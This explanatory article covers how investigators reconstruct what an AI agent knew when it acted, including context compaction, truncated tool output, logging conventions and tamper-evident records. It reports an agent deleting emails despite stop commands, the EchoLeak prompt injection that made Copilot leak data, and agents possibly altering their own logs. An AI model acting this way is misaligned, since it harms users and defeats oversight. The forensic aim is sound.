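# Reconstructing what an AI agent knew when it made a decision

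## What an agent knows at the moment it acts

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that ordinary software runs in a loop so that it can call tools (a search, a database query, a payment) and act on the results. When an agent pays the wrong person or deletes the wrong files, investigators usually want to know what it knew at the time. They use records to reconstruct its knowledge state, which is everything that bears on what it knew at the decision point. The decision point is the model call whose output contained the action under review. The knowledge state covers the text the model received, what it had learned in training, and what it could have looked up. Much of this is text that investigators can often recover word for word, which is more than they can hope for with a human witness, but the text establishes less about what the agent knew than one might expect.

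People ask what an agent knew for different reasons. An engineer wants to know which component to repair. Regulators want the sequence of causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the EU AI Act obliges providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and that the third draft of the accompanying code of practice called for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". An insurer needs to know whether the loss came from a fault the policy covers. A court may care less about the software than about whether some person or company knew, or should have found out, and the law has its own definitions of such knowledge.

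Take an invented case. An online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. On 3 March the agent approves a refund of 900 euros that the shop should not have paid. Three facts counted against the payment:

- Fact A: the agent's context contained a note that the shop had already refunded the item.
- Fact B: a fraud warning stood on line 52 of the output of a tool that the agent had called. The software around the model cut that output at line 40.
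- Fact C: a new limit of 500 euros per refund had been in force since 1 March. It was in a policy database that the agent could query and did not. The agent's search index still returned the old limit, which allowed 900 euros.

Digital Today reported an account by Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, of a similar failure in which a customer service agent approved refunds against its company's policy.

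### One turn of the loop

The ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools and returns the results. The model only produces text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) treats that text as a request rather than a decision, because nothing happens until the scaffold carries it out.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step of a turn in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold puts together general instructions, a list of the available tools, the rules on when to ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user, and a line or two about the working folder, then adds the user's message at the end. The context is the exact text and images that the model receives for one call. The scaffold's operator may not have all of it, because OpenAI's server arranges the opening items and supplies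 one of them, the system message.

The model then writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, as it works towards an answer. Next it writes either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to print a file. If it writes a tool call, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to everything that went before and calls the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message to the user instead.

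A customer asks the refund agent for 900 euros. The scaffold assembles the shop's instructions, the tool list, the customer's message and the note about the earlier refund. It also searches the shop's policy documents and places the best match, which is the old limit, in the context. This step is known as retrieval. The model writes some reasoning and calls a tool that returns the customer's account history. The history runs past line 52, but the scaffold passes on only 40 lines. On the next call, which is the decision point, the model produces an instruction to approve the refund, and the scaffold executes it.

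### The decision as a draw

The output of a model call is a draw from a probability distribution. For the refund decision:

action ~ p(action | context, weights, sampling settings)

The weights are the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, that training has fixed. The sampling settings control how random the choice of words is. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains the mechanism with its own example of a customer support agent. The model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. When the text is complete, the scaffold parses it into an action. Many different texts parse into the same action, so the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that lead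 to it.

For simplicity, the worked example treats each possible action as a single token. Looking up the order has a probability of 64%, escalating the case 20%, asking the customer to clarify 14% and refusing 2%. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens these probabilities. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 87%, and doubling it from 1 to 2 lowers that probability to 45%, although the context and the weights stay the same. An agent with exactly the same information can therefore do different things, so its approval of a refund does not by itself show that it lacked a reason to refuse.

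The formula also implies that information about the customer can affect the draw only through the context or the weights. Hydari and Iqbal add that the way servers run the model can shift the probabilities slightly, but those shifts carry no information about a refund. The fraud warning was in neither the context nor the weights, so its text cannot have influenced the approval.

Hydari and Iqbal separate the context from the agent's wider state, which covers the user's goal, the conversation, retrieved material, the tools and the environment, including live databases. Their equations condition on the whole state and leave the step from state to context implicit. That is reasonable in a tutorial on randomness, but an inquiry has to make the step explicit, because facts B and C both existed somewhere in or around the system and neither reached the context.

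### What carries over from one call to the next

The only information a language model has from earlier calls is what the surrounding software puts back into its context. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's software sends the full conversation with every request. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation for a short time, but the model still depends on the stored text. According to the same documentation, developers may also write earlier "assistant" messages themselves, so a context can contain statements that appear to be the model's own but that no model produced.

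The weights do not change during use either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, with updates released as separate new versions. When a chatbot "remembers" a user's name, software has looked the name up and placed it in the context. In October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as largely static and proposed a way to change that. If models do come to learn continuously from use, investigators will also have to establish what the weights were at the time of the decision, and the Oxford post predicts that incidents will become harder to attribute to a cause.

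The context has a maximum size, so in long sessions the scaffold has to leave things out. One common method is compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains how its coding agent, Claude Code, does this. A model summarises the history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool outputs. The agent then continues from the summary and the five most recently opened files. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later.

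An instruction that an agent demonstrably received at the start of a session can be missing from its context an hour later. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until told to. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Yue wrote that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent "lost my original instruction". This is Yue's own diagnosis, but it is consistent with how compaction works.

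Other scaffolds shorten the context without summarising it. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tests one that keeps the complete conversation in memory and builds a separate working view for each model call. Fixed rules trim older tool results from this view as space runs out. An investigator who mistook the stored conversation for the context would wrongly conclude that the model still had the trimmed text when it acted.

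### Five questions inside "did it know?"

Asking whether an agent knew something combines at least five questions, while asking the same about a person is usually one question, even if a hard one. In the refund case, the answers to these questions differ from fact to fact.

| | Fact A: already refunded | Fact B: fraud warning | Fact C: new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it in the trained weights? | No | No | No |
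| Was it in the context at the decision point? | Yes | No | No, the old limit was |
| Had the surrounding system received it without passing it on? | No | Yes | No, it sat in a database that nobody had queried |
| Could the agent have looked it up? | It had no need to | Only if some tool would return the missing lines | Yes |
| Did it affect the action? | Unclear | No | No, though the old limit may have |

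The weights hold general knowledge, such as the fact that repeated refund claims can be a sign of fraud. They are unlikely to hold recent or private information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that training data stops at a cutoff date and, for a general-purpose model, includes little of any one company's internal documents. A shop's refund limit from 1 March is therefore both too recent and too private to expect in the weights. The weights matter more when the harm depended on something widely known, such as a dangerous drug interaction, because an agent might have "known" a fact that appears nowhere in its logs.

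Whether a fact was in the context is the easiest question to answer, if someone kept the context of the right call. A record of the tool's answer is no substitute, as the fraud warning shows, because the model may not have received all of it. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this loss in their own agent, which diagnoses faults from Linux system traces. In 720 runs, its scaffold cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before they reached the model. The scaffold cut each result at a fixed length, even though the largest input filled under 6% of what the model could take, so whatever came late in the text was lost. Within the cut results, one list reached the model in 4.7% of calls and a neighbouring list in 99.3%. When they applied the same cut to a trace from a production system, it removed all 128 records of the kind that identified the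 faulty program.

The one-third rate comes from a single scaffold with a defect that its own builders had written, so it isn't evidence of a typical rate. But when the builders examined the code of seven agent frameworks, they found that two also cut tool output by position. One kept only the first 500 characters, and the other deleted the middle of any output over 20,000 characters.

Even when a fact was cut from what an agent received, the agent may have been able to infer it from the rest. In a controlled experiment, Sehgal and colleagues arranged the cut so that the culprit was missing from every listing the model received. They predicted that accuracy would fall, but the agent still named the culprit in all 15 runs, because the culprit was the busiest process in the trace and appeared at the top of other tables. The agent needed 43% more tool calls, however. Similarly, the first 40 lines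 of the account history might have given the refund agent grounds for suspicion, and a reviewer would have to read them before concluding that the cut left the agent with no sign of fraud.

The "surrounding system" can also include other agents. Anthropic describes designs in which a lead agent hands tasks to subagents, each of which may process tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. If a subagent comes across a warning and leaves it out of its summary, the warning, like line 52, reaches the system but not the model that makes the decision.

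What the agent could have looked up depends on how outside material enters its context. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) distinguishes material that a retrieval module inserts without the agent's involvement from material that enters only if the agent chooses to read it. *Memorix* (2026) adds a third route, files of standing rules that the software loads in full before the loop starts. For Fact C, the automatic search supplied the old limit, and the agent could have queried the database itself but never did.

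*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* writes the automatic route as a sum over the documents *d* in the searchable collection *D*, for a query *q* and an answer *a*:

P(a | q, D) = Σ P(a | q, d) × P(d | q, D)

The first factor is the chance of the answer given document *d*, and the second is the chance that the search returns *d*. If the index holds only the old policy, the new one never enters the sum, and a better model would not help. Similarly, *Memorix* observes that in programming, the version of a document an agent reads often determines which version of the interface it writes code for.

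An agent with a web browser could have looked up almost anything, so the important question is whether it had both access to the information and some reason to check it. The refund agent had access, but it already had an answer on the limit. How we judge its failure to check depends a good deal on whether anything signaled that the answer might be out of date, such as a date on the document or an instruction to check the database before large payments.

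Information can be in an agent's context without affecting what the agent does, so its presence is only weak evidence of uptake. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) traced tool outputs in benchmark runs and found that agents later used only 27% of the tokens, and that 36% of outputs went entirely unused. It counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. This is a rough measure, since an agent can repeat a figure without acting on it, and a line it never mentions can still affect its choice. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests recall and action separately, and gives an example of an agent that can state that the user has a pollen allergy but plans a spring outing that ignores it.

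The note about the earlier refund raises the same difficulty. Ezell and colleagues separate failures of observation, where an agent does not detect an input or give it enough attention, from failures of understanding, where it does not identify what the input means for the task. They use both terms to describe observable behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind. If this was a failure of observation, the note had no effect on the output. If it was a failure of understanding, the model might have treated the note as referring to a different item in the same order. Or the note may have lowered the probability of approval, and the model sampled an approval anyway. The context is identical in all three cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside it.

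## Recording what the agent saw and what it could have looked up

In the refund case, the shop kept the exact text its agent received. A real operator may have only a chat transcript, or a list of tool calls with their times. What investigators can establish depends largely on what the operator saved before anything went wrong. Operators have reasons to save less, because full records are large and contain customers' personal data.

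Ezell and colleagues sort what investigators need into three categories. The first, activity logs, contains the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffold, with times and identifiers. The second, system documentation and access, covers the system's design, change logs, exact version and settings, and some way for investigators to run it. The third, tool information, covers which tools the agent had, what it could do with them, how it got access to them, and what state they were in before and after it used them (the contents of a shopping cart, for example).

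Their main table links each kind of information to the causes it can help identify. It marks two kinds as useful mainly for reconstruction, by which they mean recreating or simulating the incident. One is the system's configuration, such as random seeds, version and temperature. The other is access to the model and the system, for example through a programming interface. Elsewhere they add that reconstruction also needs the complete inputs to the model. The inputs matter more than configuration or access for establishing what an agent knew. Investigators can read them to see what the agent had in front of it, even without the model or its settings, but they can't rerun the decision without the inputs.

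Published incident reports will rarely contain all this. Ezell and colleagues recommend that reports include the exact version, the non-sensitive settings and a redacted log, and that developers and deployers keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. Users have some of the information, such as which accounts they connected and which software libraries they had installed.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little investigators can learn about an incident from public information alone. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and the model behind Copilot would follow them and reveal private data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could infer that Copilot's scaffold had neither filtered out the malicious text nor caught the confidential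 output, but they could not tell why the model complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To investigate further, they would want the email as Copilot ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces, and the documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix. Even the reasoning traces might not show why the model complied, because, as Ezell and colleagues warn, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrived at an action.

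### The context at the decision point

The most important item is the input to the model call that produced the action. Software that saves it has to work at the last step before the request leaves the scaffold, after any retrieval, trimming and summarising. A chat history comes from an earlier point, before the scaffold builds the context:

context for call *n* = scaffold(history before call *n*, retrieved text, standing instructions)

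When the scaffold follows fixed rules, an investigator can reconstruct the context from the history, the other inputs and the right version of the scaffold's code. This doesn't work after compaction, because a model writes the summary and running the step again may produce a different one, such as one that keeps a sentence the original dropped. Unless someone saved the original summary, the investigator can't determine from the history exactly what the agent's context contained from that point on.

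In Summer Yue's OpenClaw case, the chat history still contains her instruction to wait for approval, so a reviewer who read only that history would conclude that the agent saw the instruction and deleted emails anyway. That conclusion would be wrong if, as Yue believes, compaction had removed the instruction from the agent's context. The Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue had tried the workflow for weeks in a test inbox. By her account, only the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, so the trial could not have exposed the problem.

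The public evidence for all this is Yue's posts and screenshots. Press accounts rely on the same posts but differ on the damage. Goldman reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reported that it trashed or archived hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete emails.

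The lost instruction doesn't explain the whole episode. The screenshot that Willison reproduced shows Yue telling the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm while it went on running commands. Those messages may not have reached the model in time, because a chat message enters the context only when the scaffold assembles the next call. Or they may have been in the context and made no difference. A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have influenced the agent. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every such instruction she could find in the agent's instruction files, but acknowledged that she might have missed one. A transcript would not be enough to tell these explanations apart, but the saved summary, the instruction files as the scaffold loaded them, and the context of each call after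 6 pm probably would be.

Software can record the full context of every call without storing most of the repeated text. It stores each piece of text once and saves, for each call, an ordered list of the pieces that went into it. Suppose a session has 200 calls and each adds 500 tokens. The last context holds 100,000 tokens, but because each context repeats most of the one before, the 200 contexts together hold 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 10 million. With this method, the session takes up little more space than the last context alone.

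### What logging software saves

Many companies already log their software's activity in formats set by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out which details of a model call a logging tool should record. Because instructions, inputs and outputs are often large and sensitive, it recommends that tools leave them out by default but let developers choose to record them.

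| Item | Status in the OpenTelemetry conventions | What an inquiry lacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, messages sent to the model, model output | Opt-in | The context itself |
| Tool definitions | Opt-in | What the agent could have called |
| Arguments and results of tool calls | Opt-in | What a tool returned before the scaffold cut it |
| Search queries and retrieved documents | Opt-in | What the search supplied |
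| Name of the model that answered | Recommended | The exact version to test |
| Temperature and similar settings | Recommended | How random the choice of words was |
| Number of tokens in and out | Recommended | The size of the context |

An operator who keeps the defaults will therefore know that a call took place, how long the input was and which model answered, but will have none of the text. The conventions are still under development and have moved to their own repository. In August 2026, TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, still described content capture as opt-in.

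The recommended items are somewhat useful even on their own. If the number of input tokens falls from 180,000 to 12,000 between two calls in the same session, the scaffold has very likely compacted or trimmed the context, although the count doesn't show what was removed. The conventions also record the model the operator requested separately from the model that answered. In their example, the operator requests "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" answers. A provider can point a general name at a newer version, so an investigator who tests the general name months later may be testing a different model.

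Even an operator who switches everything on can end up with a misleading record. *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of the fields, requires only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, so the refund log might contain only "refund-policy, 0.95". If the shop updates the document in April under the same identifier, an investigator who opens it later will find the new limit of 500 euros and wrongly conclude that the agent saw it. The record needs either the passage itself or a pointer to a version that nobody can overwrite.

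Some security software already works this way. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call just before it runs. It first freezes the call, storing every argument either as a copy or as a reference to a fixed version. If a resource allows neither, the system refuses the call. That suits a defence against attackers, but an operator who only wants a good record could let the call go ahead and save a copy of whatever came back.

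The log should record tool output twice, once as the tool returned it and once as the scaffold passed it to the model. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the result of a tool call and the messages sent to the model, so comparing them can show what the scaffold changed. However, its conventions also let logging tools shorten long messages. If a fraud warning is missing from the logged message, it may have been missing from the context too, or the logging tool may have cut it from a message that the model received in full. A logging tool that shortens text should mark each place where it does so.

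No formal standard fills these gaps yet. People presenting one proposal told a meeting of the IETF, the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards, that the IETF had no standard for verifiable agent records that work across vendors. Several people have submitted drafts, works in progress that lapse after six months unless renewed. Two drafts from August 2026 take opposite approaches to content.

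*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) forbids raw inputs and outputs in the record, largely for privacy. Each record must give the time, the agent and its version, the type of action, the outcome, and whether the software wrote the record before or after the action. Naming the model is optional. The record holds hashes of inputs, outputs, tool parameters and reasoning instead of their text. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the text. Operators who need the raw data must keep it in a separate system, linked to the record by an identifier.

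A shop that followed this draft and kept nothing else could not read what its agent had received and could only test guesses against the hash. An investigator might fetch the customer's account history again, cut it after line 40 and check whether the hash matched, but a single changed character would make the hashes differ. The draft also leaves some doubt about which text the hash covers. It defines the hash as one of the input provided to the agent, and a developer could reasonably compute that before the scaffold makes its cuts.

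*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) instead has room in the record for the content: prompts, model responses, tool inputs and outputs, and reasoning where it is available. This is much more useful for establishing what an agent knew, but it also puts a large amount of personal data into files meant to be passed between organisations as evidence. Both drafts use cryptography to expose later changes to a record.

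In practice, the best arrangement is probably to keep metadata and references in the log and the text in a separate store with stricter access. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, and Sharif also allows it. Benchmarks offer little help in comparing formats. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents software for running agents under explicit permissions. It notes that standard agent benchmarks measure whether the agent completed its task and do not fully capture whether anyone could reconstruct what it did.

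### What the operator cannot record

Some of the model's input never passes through the operator's systems. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server supplies the system message for Codex. An operator who saves every request in full still won't have that text, and may not notice when the provider changes it.

Even a complete transcript of a user's conversation with an agent can lack the hidden instructions that explain the agent's responses. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 someone modified the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to direct a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

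Reasoning is often hidden as well. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models that give customers a summary instead of the full reasoning. The refund agent's reasoning might have mentioned the earlier refund and dismissed it, and the summary might have left this out, so a fact's absence from the summary is weak evidence that the model ignored it. The OpenTelemetry list includes a count of reasoning tokens, which at least lets an operator see that, say, an 80-word summary covers 3,000 tokens of reasoning.

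Providers may also return the reasoning in encrypted form. The scaffold sends the encrypted block back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier work, which means the operator cannot read part of the context. The block is still worth saving because the provider may be able to decrypt it later. OpenAI can also perform compaction on its own servers and return the result encrypted, in which case the operator cannot check whether an instruction like Yue's survived. When a provider runs a web search on its own servers, the operator may receive only extracts from the pages the model was given.

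An investigator has to ask the provider for these items. The operator can help by saving the identifier that comes with each response, which lets the provider find the matching log entry. That entry may not exist, because providers delete logs after a time and offer some customers agreements to store nothing. A careful record lists such items as unknown, so that later readers don't mistake the saved text for the whole input.

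### What was available but not consulted

Information that the agent never looked up leaves no trace in its context, so evidence that it was available has to come from the systems around the agent. An investigator needs to show that the information existed at the time, that the agent had a working tool and the permissions to reach it, and that a query the agent might realistically have made would have returned it. All of this can change within hours of an incident, often because someone is repairing the fault, so running the same query a week later may not show what the agent could have found when it made the decision.

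Permissions are usually the first thing to settle, because a list of tools in the context shows what the model could ask for, but the account behind a tool may have lacked the right to use it. In the IETF draft *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (May 2026) argue that auditors should treat authorization as a state that changes over time, because agents gain and lose rights as they work, for instance when people approve individual steps or one agent passes narrower rights to another. Their design records each change, so an investigator can start from a known state and apply every grant and withdrawal up to the moment of the decision. Li and colleagues use a simpler device, a counter that goes up whenever someone changes the permissions, the tool schemas or the rules. If the counter had the same value at two moments, none of these changed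 in between.

An agent with permission to use a tool still could not have looked anything up if the tool was not working. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that sometimes gives generic advice because request limits keep it from reading the order history. The tool's own error and outage logs show whether a query at the relevant minute would have succeeded.

The same logs help to prove that the agent did not look something up. In the design by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, each service records the requests it observes, independently of what the agent reports. A missing entry is evidence that the agent made no query only if the service would have recorded one. Investigators can check this by looking for other requests that the service logged in the same period, preferably from the same agent.

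Search indexes are harder to reconstruct. An index is a processed copy of a collection of documents, and it lags behind the originals until the software next updates it. A document may therefore have existed, and the agent may have had permission to read it, when no search could return it. The simplest remedy is to keep dated snapshots of the index, though a nightly snapshot leaves up to a day of uncertainty, which matters if the document changed on the day of the incident. Alternatively, the software can record when each version of a document entered and left the index, so that an investigator can work out the index's contents at any moment. To find out what a particular query would have returned, the investigator also needs the search settings and the version of the model that matches queries to documents. Even then, a rebuilt index may rank close results slightly differently, because many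 search systems use approximate matching.

Databases raise a subtler problem with dates. Suppose the shop's policy table states that the 500-euro limit applies from 1 March. This does not show that a query on 3 March would have returned it. An employee might have entered the new limit on 5 March and backdated it. A database can separate the two cases if it stores both when a fact held in the world and when someone entered it, a design that database specialists call bitemporal. The SQL standard for databases has included support for it since 2011. Instead of overwriting a row, the software closes it and adds new ones. With the new limit entered on 26 February, the shop's table would look like this:

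| Limit | In force from | In force until | Entered | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €900 | 1 June 2025 | open | 28 May 2025 | 26 Feb 2026 |
| €900 | 1 June 2025 | 1 March 2026 | 26 Feb 2026 | – |
| €500 | 1 March 2026 | open | 26 Feb 2026 | – |

For a decision at time *t*, the investigator looks for the row that meets two conditions:

in force from ≤ *t* < in force until

entered ≤ *t* < replaced

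On 3 March only the third row meets both, so a query would have returned 500 euros. If the employee had instead entered the change on 5 March, the first row would still have been current on 3 March, and a query would have returned 900 euros however carefully the agent checked. A table that stores only the dates in force would look the same in both cases.

For public web pages, the investigator usually depends on archives. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports link to archived versions of tool documentation from the time of the incident, and the same method works for other pages the agent could have read with a browser. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine holds dated copies of many pages. If copies from 1 March and 9 March are identical, the page probably read the same on 3 March, but if they differ, the investigator cannot tell from the archive alone when the page changed.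 Archives also miss pages behind a login, and a site may have shown the agent's browser different content from what it showed the archive. It is harder still to find out whether the agent would have come across a page, because archives rarely keep the search results that would have led to it. For pages the agent did visit, the scaffold should save the text as it arrived.

The last source is the model's own training. To test whether a particular version had learned a fact, an investigator can ask that version about it with no tools, retrieval or history. The questions should not give away the answer, and they should be worded in several ways, since a model may answer one wording correctly and fail another. It also helps to mix in similar questions about invented facts. If the model accepts the invented facts as often as the real ones, its correct answers are probably guesses.

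Frequent correct answers in such tests are good evidence that the weights contain the fact, though not that the fact played any part in the decision. Failures are weaker evidence that the fact is missing. If a model fails a question 100 times out of 100, its true success rate on that question could still be as high as about 3% (at the 95% confidence level), and a different question might bring the fact out. The test must also be run on the version of the model that made the decision, which the provider may have withdrawn.

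### Facts B and C in the refund case

A record of the refund decision that follows these principles might look like this. The details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision point | 3 March 2026, 10:14:07, second model call of the session |
| Model | Dated version as returned by the provider, with the response identifier |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, no seed |
| Context | Full text, stored as an ordered list of pieces |
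| Retrieved passage | Refund policy, version 7, full text: limit of €900 from 1 June 2025, no end date |
| Search index | Last updated 20 February |
| Account history as received | 61 lines |
| Account history as passed on | Lines 1 to 40, with no notice that the scaffold had cut it |
| Tools offered | Account history (with an optional starting line), policy database, refund, escalation to staff |
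| Permissions | Read access to the policy database since 12 January, no later change |
| Reasoning | Provider's summary, plus the encrypted original |
| Output | Request to refund €900, which the scaffold ran at 10:14:09 |
| Unknown | Any instructions that the provider added |

For Fact B, the investigator compares the two versions of the account history. Line 52, which contains the fraud warning, is in the output the scaffold received but not in the part it passed on to the agent. The investigator then searches the rest of the stored context in case the warning reached the agent another way, such as in a note from staff. If it did not, the warning was never in the agent's context.

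Whether the agent could have obtained the warning depends on the tool definitions. The account history tool accepts a starting line, so a second request beginning at line 41 would have returned the warning if the scaffold had not cut that output as well. But the scaffold gave no notice of the first cut, so nothing in the context indicated that there was more to read, and the agent had no particular reason to make a second request. If the scaffold had added a line saying that 21 lines were missing, the agent's failure to request them would look considerably worse.

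The investigator needs more sources to establish fact C. The policy database's two sets of dates show that staff entered the 500-euro limit on 26 February, five days before the decision. The permissions record shows that the agent could read the database on 3 March. The database's own log contains queries from other programs at 10:05 and 10:20 but none from the refund agent during its session, which is good evidence that the agent did not query the database. Finally, the investigator restores a copy of the database as it stood at 10:14 and runs the query that the agent's tool would have sent, which returns 500 euros.

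The record also shows that the search returned the old limit because the software had last updated the index on 20 February, before anyone entered the new limit. The passage in the context gave a start date but no end date, so nothing in it showed that it was out of date. The investigator should also check the shop's stored instructions for any rule about confirming limits before large payments. Such a rule would matter a great deal in assessing constructive knowledge, which is what the law treats someone as knowing because they should have found it out.

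## Keeping the record intact and using it as evidence

The record of the refund decision is useful only if nobody has changed it since 3 March. Both the shop, which holds the log, and the vendor whose scaffold cut the fraud warning may have reasons to change it. Even an honest operator may have to convince an opponent that the log is unaltered.

### What a hash chain detects

Storing a hash beside each log entry does little by itself, because anyone who edits an entry can compute a new hash to match. A hash chain makes each hash depend on everything that came before it:

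h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i−1))

H is the hash function, entry_i is the content of entry *i*, and h_(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value instead.

Suppose the refund log has three entries, and someone deletes line 52 from the first to hide that there was ever a fraud warning. The hashes below are invented and shortened, since SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.

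| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account history as the tool returned it | 7c1e | 09d3 |
| 2 | Context for the second model call | 4b90 | a6f7 |
| 3 | Request to refund €900 | e52a | 31bc |

A reviewer who recomputes the first hash gets 09d3 instead of 7c1e and knows that something has changed. If the editor replaces the stored hash with 09d3, the first entry passes, but the second fails because the software computed 4b90 from 7c1e. The editor therefore has to replace every later hash too. The whole chain then passes, and the only sign of the edit is the final hash, which is now 31bc instead of e52a. Someone who controls the entire log can rebuild it undetected unless another party has a copy of the old final hash.

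The end of a hash chain is the easiest part to tamper with undetected. In Sharif's draft format, each record carries the hash of the record before it, so nothing in the chain exposes a change to the last record. Someone can also remove records from the end and leave a shorter chain that passes every check. The draft's remedy is a closing record, which should give the number of records in the session. But a crash can also leave a session without a closing record, so a missing one is suspicious but doesn't prove tampering.

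An intact chain is evidence that the entries have not changed since the software wrote them, but not that they were complete or true. If the scaffold never logs the account history, the remaining entries still form a consistent chain. The chain also cannot reveal false data that the software recorded accurately, such as a wrong balance from a faulty tool. Falsified tool records were part of an incident in July 2026.

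Entries are harder to omit if the software has to write them before it acts. For high-risk systems, Sharif's draft requires one record before any action that moves money or changes an outside system, and expects another with the result. An operator can go further and have the software hold each tool call until it has saved the first record. Other companies' records can also reveal missing entries. If the payment processor has a refund request that does not appear in the shop's log, the log is incomplete.

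### Signatures, timestamps and independent capture

A digital signature ties a record to whoever holds a secret key. The signing software combines the key with the record's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. An intruder who edits the log without the secret key cannot produce valid signatures for the changed records. If the shop holds the key itself, it can edit records and sign them again, so signatures protect the log from outsiders and from the company that stores it, but not from an operator that holds the key.

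An outside party has to hold some of the evidence to constrain the operator. One option in Sharif's draft is a time-stamping authority, an organisation that signs a hash together with the current time. The operator sends only the hash, so the authority never sees customers' data. If the authority stamped e52a at 10:15 on 3 March, the shop cannot later present a chain ending in 31bc as the log it held at that time.

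This arrangement leaves two gaps. With hourly timestamps, an operator has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries before the next timestamp fixes them. An operator could also prepare two versions of a log, have the authority stamp both, and later produce the more convenient one. Depositing every hash in order with a party that keeps them all, such as an insurer, would be safer because a second version of the same session would then be visible.

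The agent may also be able to alter its log. Many agents can run commands and edit files, so an agent might delete a log while freeing disk space, or change it by following hidden instructions in an email. The software that captures the record should therefore run under an account the agent cannot use and write to storage the agent cannot change.

Sharif's draft distinguishes self-recording, in which the agent writes its own log, from independent recording by a separate component. That component could be a gateway that all the agent's traffic passes through, or a monitoring program with its own signing key. The draft describes such a component as having no incentive to omit or alter records. That may be true of the software, but the same company often runs both the gateway and the agent, and it may have a strong incentive. A gateway also misses anything that does not pass through it, such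 as a command the scaffold runs on its own machine.

### How long records last

The model provider's copy often disappears first. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Anthropic deleted them within 30 days, and Google kept those from its Gemini API for 55 days. There were exceptions. For example, Anthropic could keep material for up to two years if it had flagged it as violating its usage policy, so a record of a harmful session might last longer than that of an ordinary one. Providers revise these terms, so an investigator should look up the ones that applied on the date of the incident.

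Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider stores neither the input nor the output after answering, with exceptions such as legal obligations. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. But it removes the one copy of the input that the operator does not control. It can also remove the only copy of anything the operator never received, such as the full reasoning. An operator with such an agreement therefore needs to keep better records of its own.

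European data protection law also limits what companies can keep. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they may collect only the personal data they need, may keep it only as long as they need it, and must often erase it on request. The law makes exceptions for data that a company is legally required to keep or needs for legal claims. A shop can therefore keep the log of a disputed refund, but will find it harder to justify keeping every session for years in case a dispute arises.

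The argument for keeping more is that harm is often discovered late, and the person harmed rarely has a copy of the log. Someone whose loan application an agent wrongly rejected may not learn of the error for a year. Since claimants usually have to prove their case, early deletion tends to favour the company that deleted the log.

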